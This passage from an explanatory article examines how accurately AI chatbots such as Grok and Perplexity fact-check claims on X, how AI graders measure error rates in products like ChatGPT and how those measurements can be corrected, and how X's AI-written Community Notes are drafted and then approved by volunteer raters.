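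The models did far better when the researchers gave them the summaries closest to each claim from a database of summarized PolitiFact articles. The best combination reached 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that lack of access to the right information limits these models more than their reasoning does.

That is a fair reading for claims that are repeated, as political claims often are. But the summaries came from the same organisation whose ratings the models had to predict, so the 0.90 measures how well a model can find and apply an existing fact-check. It is little evidence of how well a model can judge a claim that nobody has checked, and an operator can't build a database of fact-checks in advance for everything a chatbot might say.

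The low scores also overstate how often the models misjudge claims in ways that matter to users. Rating a "Mostly True" claim as "Half True" counts as a full error, though two careful people might disagree on the rating.

### Grok and Perplexity against hired fact-checkers

People on X now regularly ask AI to check claims in public. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, the first months in which users could tag it in replies. In 17.8% of them, the user asked whether something was true. Most users tagged Grok only once, and its replies typically reached small audiences.

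In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, a search chatbot with an account on X, between February and September 2025. The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both rated. For 13.6% of these posts, one bot said the post was true and the other said it was false.

The researchers compared the bots' ratings with those of professional fact-checkers to find out which ratings were right. In the February 2026 version of the study, which used 100 posts, Grok matched the fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than either bot matched them. A version from September used 188 posts, three hired professionals and three possible ratings (true, false and uncertain). Wack and Warren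 report that in that version Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

A fact-checker judged by a colleague's ratings would seem to fail 41% of the time, almost as often as Grok. So some of Grok's disagreements must come from the fact-checkers' own mistakes, or from posts with no clear answer.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that each post has one correct rating, and that fact-checkers who get it wrong pick either of the other two at random, independently of their colleagues. Two fact-checkers would then agree 59.3% of the time if each was right on about 75% of posts. Even a perfect checker would match any one of them only 75% of the time, and Grok's 57.9% agreement rate would mean it was right on about 73% of posts. Real errors surely don't fit these assumptions, because people who read the same news sites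 make the same mistakes, and "false" is easier to confuse with "uncertain" than with "true". Still, the model shows that Grok could be right much more often than 58% of the time, and that many of its verdicts would be wrong even if it matched the professionals' accuracy.

The near-tie is uncertain because, with 188 posts, either figure could easily be off by several points. In the earlier sample, the gap was 9.5 points. The version of Grok also matters. In the February study, Grok models accessed through the API, the interface for software developers, agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. The API models' rate of agreement with fact-checkers was not significantly different from the rate at which fact-checkers agreed with each other. Tests of the API may therefore overstate how often the bot on X agrees with fact-checkers.

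Earlier research found more agreement among fact-checkers. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), fact-checkers from different organisations typically agree to a high degree. The difference probably arises because organisations choose claims that they can settle and that seem worth an article, whereas people tag Grok under jokes, rumours and half-quoted statistics.

### What people ask Grok, and what it answers

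Wack and Warren, of the University of Zurich and Clemson University, examined what these requests are about. Their 10% random sample of replies on X that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true" in January and February 2026 contained 47,899 requests. After they dropped deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts remained. Users chose which posts to question, and for most of the posts there is no sign of whether a person or an AI system made them.

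Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4% of them true. Of all the posts it answered, including those where it gave a mixed answer or refused to judge, it called 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on 2.1%. The true share varied little by subject, from 49% for religion and identity to 58% for science and climate. Posts that Grok called false drew more requests each, so counting requests instead of posts lowers the true share to 46.9%. About a quarter of the requests seemed to be sarcastic or not real questions, but excluding them changed the main figure by less than two percentage points.

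Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts in a database of 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true". Test sets built from such archives therefore contain few true claims that a checker could wrongly label false. A checker that leans towards "false" would do well on them but badly on X, where about half of the questioned posts may be accurate.

That half is Grok's own estimate, so Wack and Warren had Perplexity's search model independently judge a sample of 600 requests. When the model reached a clear verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Adjusting for the disagreements gives a true share of 50.2%, plus or minus about four points.

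These rates are far above the 57.9% agreement with professionals, but the tests differ. Wack and Warren asked Perplexity only about the central claim and left out posts that it couldn't resolve. If those posts count as disagreements, the rates fall to about 75% and 71%. Wack and Warren also point out that two models searching the same web can share a mistake. The comparison with Perplexity makes it unlikely that Grok's even split comes from answering "true" half the time regardless of the claim, but it doesn't show how often Grok is right.

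Users can rarely verify the answers themselves, because only 30.4% of Grok's replies gave a link or named a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and 9.8% gave no source.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, read each of Grok's replies and classified its verdict as true, false, mixed or declined. To check these labels, two people classified 100 of the replies themselves. They agreed with each other on 84% (a kappa of 0.76), and each agreed with Claude on 74% (a kappa of about 0.6). Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a hedged answer counted as "mixed". When Claude and a person both chose "true" or "false", they agreed 96% to 97% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 99% of the time, though these higher figures leave out about a third of the replies. Classification errors therefore probably had little effect on the 51.4%, but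 they could have changed the 20% for mixed answers. Even perfect classification would show only what Grok said about a post, not whether Grok was right.

Grok's verdict was the only one available for most of these posts. When Wack and Warren checked, 3.3% displayed a Community Note. The typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, which usually answered within about a minute. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but X doesn't display such notes.

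### Old falsehoods, new images and half-truths

AI checkers do best on stable, well-documented facts and on falsehoods that someone has already debunked. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) reports on 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. NPR ran the test with the ratings company NewsGuard and judged the answers against NewsGuard's fact-check documents, so professionals already knew about every story.

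The choice of claims and products can change the result a good deal. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). NewsGuard sells its ratings and data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

New claims and fake images are harder to check. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked AI models about false claims and fake content circulating online, before and after publishing its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models described an AI-made picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Some models that were wrong at first gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact.

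Full Fact picked the material because it was misleading, so the 39 failures can't serve as an error rate. It also used the API versions of ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models, some of which newer ones have since replaced. The later corrections are more informative, because they suggest that the models had found an article identifying the fake rather than learned to recognize it themselves. An AI checker of this kind is least reliable in the first hours, when a fake spreads fastest and no such article exists.

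Grok's checks of war footage show the same pattern. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's research lab (DFRLab), examined how X users relied on Grok during the June 2025 fighting, when fake footage of strikes was circulating. Chopra (2025) reported for AFP in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* that its answers were inaccurate and contradictory. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok still sometimes failed to spot manipulated images a year later, in another Middle East conflict. In other cases it answered correctly and cited professionals, including the fact-checking site Factnameh.

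Full Fact found that AI summaries in Google's image search also misdescribed widely shared videos that supposedly came from wars in Ukraine, Gaza and elsewhere (The Independent's *Fact check*). Checking an image often requires finding where it first appeared or spotting signs of forgery, and a text search for the caption does neither. Large studies of Grok provide little evidence about this weakness, because only 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's sample were about whether an image or video was authentic.

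Breaking news is hard to check when no reliable report exists yet. The best chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' test mostly coped with same-day news, but the BBC had already reported it reliably. With a rumour, the checker may find only other people repeating it, and the honest verdict is "not known yet". Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most*, which introduces a public tracker of these requests, strongly advises against relying on Grok for a single verdict on fast-moving news or conflict images, though it allows that Grok may be right more often than wrong overall.

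Some statements are true only in certain places or at certain times. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated figures as current. A checker will make the same mistake if it applies an English rule to a statement about Scotland, even if the rule comes from a genuine government page.

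Partly true posts leave the most room for disagreement. Of the posts that Grok rated "mixed" and Perplexity could resolve, Perplexity judged 60% to be accurate in their central claim. Wack and Warren also found 152 posts that Grok had called true but that displayed a Community Note. Claude classified the 171 notes on these posts, though nobody checked its classifications. It found that 57% of the notes called the central claim false, so either Grok or the note was wrong. Another 37% did not dispute the central claim but objected to the framing, missing context, a detail or outdated information, so Grok and the note could both be right. One of these notes granted that "the core story is true" before correcting two minor facts.

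## Using AI graders to count errors in live products

To estimate how often a chatbot gets facts wrong, a company usually collects the chatbot's answers to a sample of real user prompts, or prompts that resemble them. A grader then lists the factual claims in each answer and checks them, often by searching the web. The company reports the share of claims marked wrong, the share of answers with a major error, or both.

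Even a very large sample of real traffic has gaps. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The error rate may well be different in those conversations, such as when someone asks about an uploaded contract.

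### The GPT-5 audit

The best-documented audit is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is the report on tests and risks that a company publishes with a new model.) OpenAI gave four of its models prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. A grader with web access then looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
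|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column helps show whether a model avoids errors by making fewer claims. gpt-5-thinking made almost as many correct claims per answer as o3, so shorter answers don't explain its lower error rate. gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o, which may explain a little of why fewer of its answers had a major error.

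Most of the errors seem to have been minor. gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer. At a 4.5% error rate, about 29% of answers would contain at least one error if errors fell on claims at random, but only 4.8% had a major one. The errors must therefore have been mostly minor, or concentrated in a few answers. The grader decides which errors count as major, and OpenAI's published test of the grader covers only its judgments of whether claims were true.

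In that test, people independently judged claims that the grader had extracted, and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. This is plausible, since Forum AI's senior fact-checker also sided with the machine in most of the disputes they reviewed. But OpenAI doesn't report how many claims people judged, how often they agreed with each other, or whether the inspectors knew which verdict was the grader's. It also doesn't report how many disagreements were false alarms and how many were misses, which an outsider would need to know to correct the error rates.

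The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with the results. The grader flagged only 12.9% of claims in GPT-4o's answers, the worst of the four. Even if people had rejected all of those flags, that would explain only about half of the 25% disagreement. The rest would have to be errors that people marked and the grader passed, which is unlikely if the grader finds more errors than people do. The test claims probably included many more errors or hard cases than ordinary traffic, as Forum AI's did, which would make the 75% a poor estimate of agreement in the audit itself.

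OpenAI used a different grader for a second test, on public prompts that ask for biographies or detailed explanations. o3 listed the claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the full answer, and used a browser to mark each claim true, false or unsure. By this count, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, whether or not the models could browse while answering. The 75% agreement figure is for the traffic grader and doesn't measure this one's reliability.

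### Later system cards

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the traffic audit for GPT-5.2. With browsing on, the grader marked under 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims as wrong in each of five fields, including law, tax and news. The update gives no new figure for the grader's agreement with people.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a different sample of conversations, those in which users had flagged an earlier model's answer as wrong. It measures whether the new model repeats the flagged error and whether it makes any error at all. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in production and warns against reading them as production rates.

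Such a sample is useful for checking whether OpenAI has fixed known problems, but it has two biases. Users flag only the errors they notice, so the most convincing falsehoods are probably underrepresented. If many of the flagged answers came from the comparison model, the sample also overrepresents that model's weaknesses and makes its successor look better.

A model's measured improvement can also depend heavily on whether the grader counts wrong claims or answers that contain an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on user-flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. Suppose the 23% means a fall in the share of wrong claims. An answer with ten claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong,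 has a 40% chance of containing an error. If the 5% falls to 3.85% but the answer grows to 13 claims, the chance is still 40%.

Anthropic reports a different kind of factual test for its model Mythos 5.1, in which the model answers questions from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower. Such questions normally have a known answer, which makes grading easier, but they are more like quiz questions than like what users ask.

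### False alarms in content labels

OpenAI also uses graders to label answers that break its content policies. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations, so these were false alarms by the grader. OpenAI also found false alarms when it reviewed GPT-5.2's failures on a test of images related to self-harm.

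When a score is disappointing, staff have more reason to reread the answers that the grader failed than the ones it passed. Their reviews will therefore tend to remove false alarms but leave missed errors in place.

A change in measurement can also look like a change in the model. OpenAI estimated that about 0.047% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would break its harassment policy, and 0.056% of GPT-5.5's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.0086%, about a sixth of the GPT-5.5 figure. Most of that drop must come from a new measurement pipeline, because OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it ran both models through that pipeline. OpenAI warns that its estimates from the two cards are not comparable. It also says that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours, and that its grader for "fabricated facts" is known to have lower precision.

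To make these estimates, researchers take a real conversation up to a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and grade that reply before release. Williams and colleagues compared such forecasts with what happened after release and found that most were within a factor of two to five. But they used the same graders both times. A grader that wrongly flags some type of harmless answer would do so before and after release, so the forecast would still seem accurate.

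### Correcting a measured rate

An operator that has measured its grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct the count. The grader's flags consist of the wrong claims it catches and the correct claims it wrongly flags:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

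Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend publishing the corrected rate with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the grader.

The 90%/90% checker described earlier flagged 14% of claims, and from that figure the formula recovers the true error rate: 0.04 ÷ 0.80, or 5%. The answer changes a great deal with small changes in specificity:

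| Specificity (sensitivity 0.90) | True error rate when the grader flags 14% |
|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0% |
| 0.88 | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 5.0% |
| 0.92 | 7.3% |

Sensitivity matters much less than specificity here. With specificity fixed at 0.90, raising sensitivity from 0.80 to 1.00 lowers the estimated true rate only from 5.7% to 4.4%. Among 1,000 claims with 50 errors, changing specificity by one percentage point changes the number of flags by 9.5, while the same change in sensitivity changes it by 0.5.

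An operator whose product rarely makes errors should devote most of its human checking to correct claims. Estimating a specificity of about 0.90 to within two percentage points takes human verdicts on almost 900 correct claims.

Small tests leave a lot of room for error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, used a model to label pairs of review comments as similar or not. The model correctly labeled 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968. With only three false alarms, the real false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The study uses a formula to correct the measured rate of similar pairs for the model's errors. When the measured rate is below 3.2%, the formula gives a negative number, and the study sets the result to zero. A corrected rate of zero therefore means only that false alarms could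 explain all the pairs flagged as similar.

Pinterest deals with even rarer events. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses AI labels on a daily sample to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. The posts come from users, and the labels concern policy rather than truth. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts, and the grader catches 90% of the violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless posts, about half of its flags are false alarms and the measured rate is 90% too high.

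Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms. When the measured rate rises suddenly, staff relabel the same posts and send the ones that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the rise as real. The company normally reports the uncorrected rate, but applies the formula once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between AI and human labels nears the smallest change it wants to detect. By the first rule, OpenAI's measured rate of 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking would need correcting unless OpenAI's grader wrongly flags fewer than 0.45% of correct claims. OpenAI has published nothing that would show whether it does.

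A low measured error rate limits how many false alarms the grader could have raised, but not how many errors it could have missed. If the grader flagged 4.5% of claims, it passed roughly 95% or more of the correct ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined AI agents that handle transactions in live conversations, and found that the grader caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. The grader flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper points out that a measured rate of 0% can't be used to infer the true rate unless people also check a sample. If a grader catches a fifth of defects and never gives a false alarm, a measured rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%.

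### When a comparison between models survives

A faulty grader can still rank two models correctly if it makes mistakes at the same rates on both. The measured gap between their error rates is then the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. Suppose OpenAI's traffic grader had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97 on both gpt-5-thinking and o3. The true error rate would be 2.2% for gpt-5-thinking, instead of the measured 4.5%, and 14.5% for o3, instead of 12.7%. The reduction in wrong claims would then be about 85%, rather than the 65% OpenAI reported.

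An AI grader's comparison of two models can be misleading if one model's answers are harder to grade, perhaps because they cover more recent events or more obscure facts. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of one model's correct claims and 6% of the other's, it will report a gap of about three percentage points between two equally accurate models. OpenAI's grader found more "fabricated facts" in GPT-5.5's answers than in GPT-5.4 Thinking's, but OpenAI believes that removing personal details from the conversations may cause false alarms, possibly at different rates for the two models.

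*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that an AI grader can rank two models in the wrong order, and that correcting its scores can make the error larger. Fiedler, who works at the jobs company Indeed, had AI graders mark answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but one grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with a single shared estimate of the grader's sensitivity and specificity widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

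The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. On a scale where 0 means useless and 1 means perfect (sensitivity + specificity − 1), it scored 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen. The formula divides by this score, so low scores magnify any mismatch between the models. When Fiedler measured the grader separately on each model, the formula no longer produced a confident wrong answer, but its interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method that relies more on the human labels when the grader is poor ranked the models correctly, though it overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at about 15 points.

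Even a better grader can mislead when two models are nearly tied. On mathematics, the two models were only 0.3 points apart, and Mistral Large's grading accuracy did not differ significantly between them. Its raw verdicts still showed Gemma behind by 4.6 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

These were small models and exam answers, so the size of the errors won't carry over to ChatGPT, but the lesson about small gaps probably will. False alarms alone could explain the whole gap between o3's 12.7% and gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% only if OpenAI's grader wrongly flagged at least eight more of every hundred correct claims by o3 than by gpt-5-thinking, which seems unlikely. But grader errors could easily reverse OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.2 Thinking was "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. Fiedler advises testing the grader on each model separately and making a weaker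 claim if the results differ.

### Graders that favour their own family

In OpenAI's second GPT-5 test, o3 graded its own answers and those of its successor. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to label answers by models up to GPT-5.4. A grader might be lenient with its own answers or those of closely related models because it favours text that resembles its own, or because it learned the same falsehoods in training.

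Evidence on whether AI graders favour their own output is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested graders that handle both images and text, and found that all of them tended to score their own output higher than other graders did. The effect was small for GPT-4o and large for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which in one example scored its own flawed answer 0.239 points above the average of 0.761. Models in the Qwen family also seemed to favour each other, with a positive result in nine of twelve pairings.

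Some of this apparent favouritism could be justified, since a strong model's answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that still found family bias after adjusting for answer quality, and other work that found it when graders followed a fixed list of criteria. But *CAREBench* (2026), which had three AI judges label chatbot answers for risks to children, found no strong sign that judges gave lower failure rates to models from their own family. In Fiedler's biology test, a grader from the Gemma family also ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen, although Gemma 3 was the better model.

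It is therefore hard to say how using o3 to grade both its own answers and those of its successor, gpt-5-thinking, affected OpenAI's results. If o3 was more lenient with its own answers, gpt-5-thinking's real lead was more than fivefold, and if it was more lenient with gpt-5-thinking's, the lead was smaller. Having people grade a set of claims, with separate results for each model, would show whether o3 favored either one.

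Shared mistakes are the bigger worry for factual labels, because even an impartial grader can miss an error that it would make itself. An earlier study of more than 350 models found that on some tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Web search should help, unless the writer and the grader find the same incorrect page.

### Whether a mixed panel helps

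If graders from several companies made independent mistakes, a majority vote of nine fairly good ones would almost always be right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested such a panel at Apple with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one short text followed from another or contradicted it, which is close to checking an answer against a document, though the texts were not chatbot output. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the right answer.

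To find out how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors correlated:

effective votes = number of graders ÷ (1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation was 0.39, so nine graders were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. Adding graders would barely help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

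The panel was right on 72.0% of the items in the main set, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. On two other sets, the best single grader was more accurate than the panel, at 84.2% compared with 77.7% and 91.2% compared with 88.7%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. People disagreed on many of the items, so accuracy was lower than it would be on ordinary claims, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the correlation between the graders' errors in the main set.

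All nine graders were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one. In about half of those 51 items, the graders saw a contradiction where most people saw none. In a fact-checking panel, the same tendency would produce unanimous false alarms. When all nine graders gave the same verdict, it was right 91% of the time, so an operator that treated unanimous verdicts as settled would accept a wrong verdict about one time in eleven.

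An earlier study favoured panels, but it compared them with the average single grader rather than the best one, so both results can be true. A panel is a reasonable choice for an operator that doesn't know which grader is best, but a sample of human labels would identify a good one and save the cost of the rest. A panel can also dilute one model's favouritism. In *CAREBench*, a panel with equal votes produced much the same conclusions about the models as one with weighted votes, although it agreed less well with people (a kappa of 0.50).

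No panel of graders or correction formula removes the need for human labels. Kohli cites a theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues that if a grader is no more capable than the model it judges, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit probably applied when OpenAI used o3 to grade gpt-5-thinking.

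## How AI-written context notes are drafted, filtered and approved on X

On X, AI-written context notes appear publicly under posts, and volunteers decide which notes everyone sees. The graders that companies run on live traffic, by contrast, aren't visible to the public. X's notes cover posts, including those with AI-made images, but not chatbot answers in private chats, so results from X apply to chatbots only by analogy.

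Since September 2025, anyone who passes X's entry tests has been able to run an AI note writer. The most productive one is X's own open-source Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by the team behind the Community Writer (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), describes how the tool worked in June 2026, when it wrote 52% of the notes that reached "rated helpful". All the figures on its pipeline come from X.

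### One post through the Community Writer

Suppose someone posts a photo of a flooded airport and writes that it shows Lisbon this morning, but the photo was taken six years earlier during a storm in another city.

Users bring posts to the AI writers' attention by formally requesting a note or by replying with a question such as "@grok is this true?" X sorts the posts into four feeds by the strength of these signals. One question to Grok can be enough to put a post in the largest feed, which received about 24,400 posts a day. Posts move to smaller feeds as formal requests accumulate. The smallest feed received 428 posts a day. These are the most likely to get a helpful note, but their median age was over ten hours, compared with about three hours in the largest feed.

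**Predicting success.** A small neural network, the Notable Post Model, estimates whether any note on the post could be rated helpful. It uses the post's text, its views and replies, the author's follower count and what happened to earlier notes on that author's posts. It doesn't check where the photo came from. If few people had seen the flood post, the model would probably drop it, whether or not the post was true, because a note on it would never get enough ratings.

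**Research and drafting.** Two models then separately research the photo and draft notes. Grok 4.20 works from detailed instructions, while CN Grok needs only a short prompt because X has trained it further on Community Notes data. Both can search the web and X, open links and examine images and video. CN Grok also sees the X posts that users most often suggested as sources. Either model can decline to write a note if the post isn't misleading or there isn't enough evidence.

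Otherwise, each model writes up to three drafts. Another model, ClaimOpinion, picks the best draft from each set by predicting whether raters will think the note addresses the claim without adding opinion. X limits AI writers to 280 characters per note and requires a link to a source.

**Rejection.** Three checks can stop a draft:

- The Helpfulness Rejector, another customised Grok model, predicts whether raters will accept this note on this post. It is more lenient when many users have asked for a note.
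- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the writer's last 100 successful notes and its last 100 failures, and blocks drafts that repeat a specific mistake.
- The Screenshot Rejector looks at images of the post and of the pages the draft cites. To show that the flood photo is old, a cited page must contain exactly the same photo. A report on the earlier flood with a different picture won't do.

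An AI-made flood would probably be harder to source, since there is no earlier original to find.

Once volunteers start rating the note, a Deletion Model checks the rating counts every 60 seconds, grouped by the raters' usual viewpoints, and withdraws the note if it looks unlikely to succeed. The model normally waits for five ratings but can act on three or four when it is very confident. This saves volunteers from spending time on notes that will probably fail.

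If the Community Writer first processed a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can process the post again 45 minutes later, when users may have suggested better sources. If a note it submitted has not yet succeeded, it drafts revisions one hour and three hours after submission, and a fourth rejector blocks revisions that change little.

Miller and colleagues published the share of posts that passed each stage. Each percentage below is out of the posts that passed the previous stage, except that the "drafted" column excludes posts the Community Writer had already annotated.

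| Feed | Posts, 2–29 June | Passed success prediction | Drafted | Submitted | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 100% (model switched off) | 80.6% | 28.4% | 10.5% |
| Large | 64,627 | 86.4% | 80.5% | 29.8% | 7.9% |
| XL | 181,702 | 54.4% | 72.1% | 20.2% | 9.6% |
| XXL | 682,889 | 17.1% | 65.9% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Second attempts | 182,143 | 7.8% | 58.6% | 13.4% | 5.2% |
| Revisions | 37,388 | 98.0% | 98.3% | 3.8% | 5.7% |

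In the largest feed, about one post in 720 got a helpful note from the Community Writer. Across all six rows, the system drafted notes about 240,000 times and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were rated helpful. These totals count a post again each time it came back.

The filters also discard posts that deserved a note. The largest feed included 73% of the posts on which people wrote a successful note, but the Notable Post Model removed about a quarter of these, which lowered the share to 56%.

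Nearly every stage predicts what raters will like. X trained CN Grok, ClaimOpinion, the Helpfulness Rejector, the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model on earlier ratings or their outcomes. The writers research the facts, and so can the Helpfulness Rejector, which has web search but is trained to predict raters' approval rather than whether a note is true. The Screenshot Rejector compares a draft directly with its sources, but only for posts with images or video. If raters tend to reject a certain kind of accurate note, the system will learn to stop submitting it. Miller and colleagues measure success by ratings and report no separate test of the notes' accuracy.

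### How ratings decide which notes appear

Volunteers see a label telling them that the note is AI-written. They rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. A simple average of these ratings would let the larger political side decide. X instead uses a method from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the original version of Community Notes. It treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

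predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system computes the values that best reproduce all the ratings on the platform. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports a scale of roughly 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, with new values every hour. The system infers raters' viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without being given their political leanings. In practice, negative values match left-leaning rating patterns and positive values match right-leaning ones.

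When a rater and a note have viewpoint scores with the same sign, the product of those scores is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The formula therefore attributes positive ratings from raters on the note's own side to their shared viewpoint and leaves the note's helpfulness score largely unchanged. To appear publicly, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass further checks. A note with a helpfulness score of −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Notes with helpfulness scores between these two thresholds need more ratings.

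In a made-up example with two notes, the overall mean is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of 0, and raters' viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the left | 80, averaging 0.90 | 50, averaging 0.76 |
| Ratings from the right | 20, averaging 0.10 | 50, averaging 0.64 |
| Average of all ratings | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.40 | −0.06 |
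| Note's helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Outcome | Stays hidden | Appears |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.4) = 0.9 for raters on the left and 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.4) = 0.1 for raters on the right, which matches the ratings. Note A has the higher average only because most of its raters came from the side that liked it. Note B's average is slightly lower, but both sides mostly approve of it.

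The example leaves out X's penalty on scores that move away from zero, which keeps them small unless the ratings justify otherwise. The penalty is five times as strong for helpfulness as for viewpoint. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* explains that the system therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoints before crediting a note with helpfulness.

The penalty also explains why notes with few ratings score low. It stays the same size however many ratings a note has, while the evidence against it grows with every rating, so notes with little evidence are "pulled more strongly toward zero", in the words of *Two Fault Lines* (2026). Laprevotte calculates that each note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness:

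score ≈ helpfulness shown by the real ratings × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

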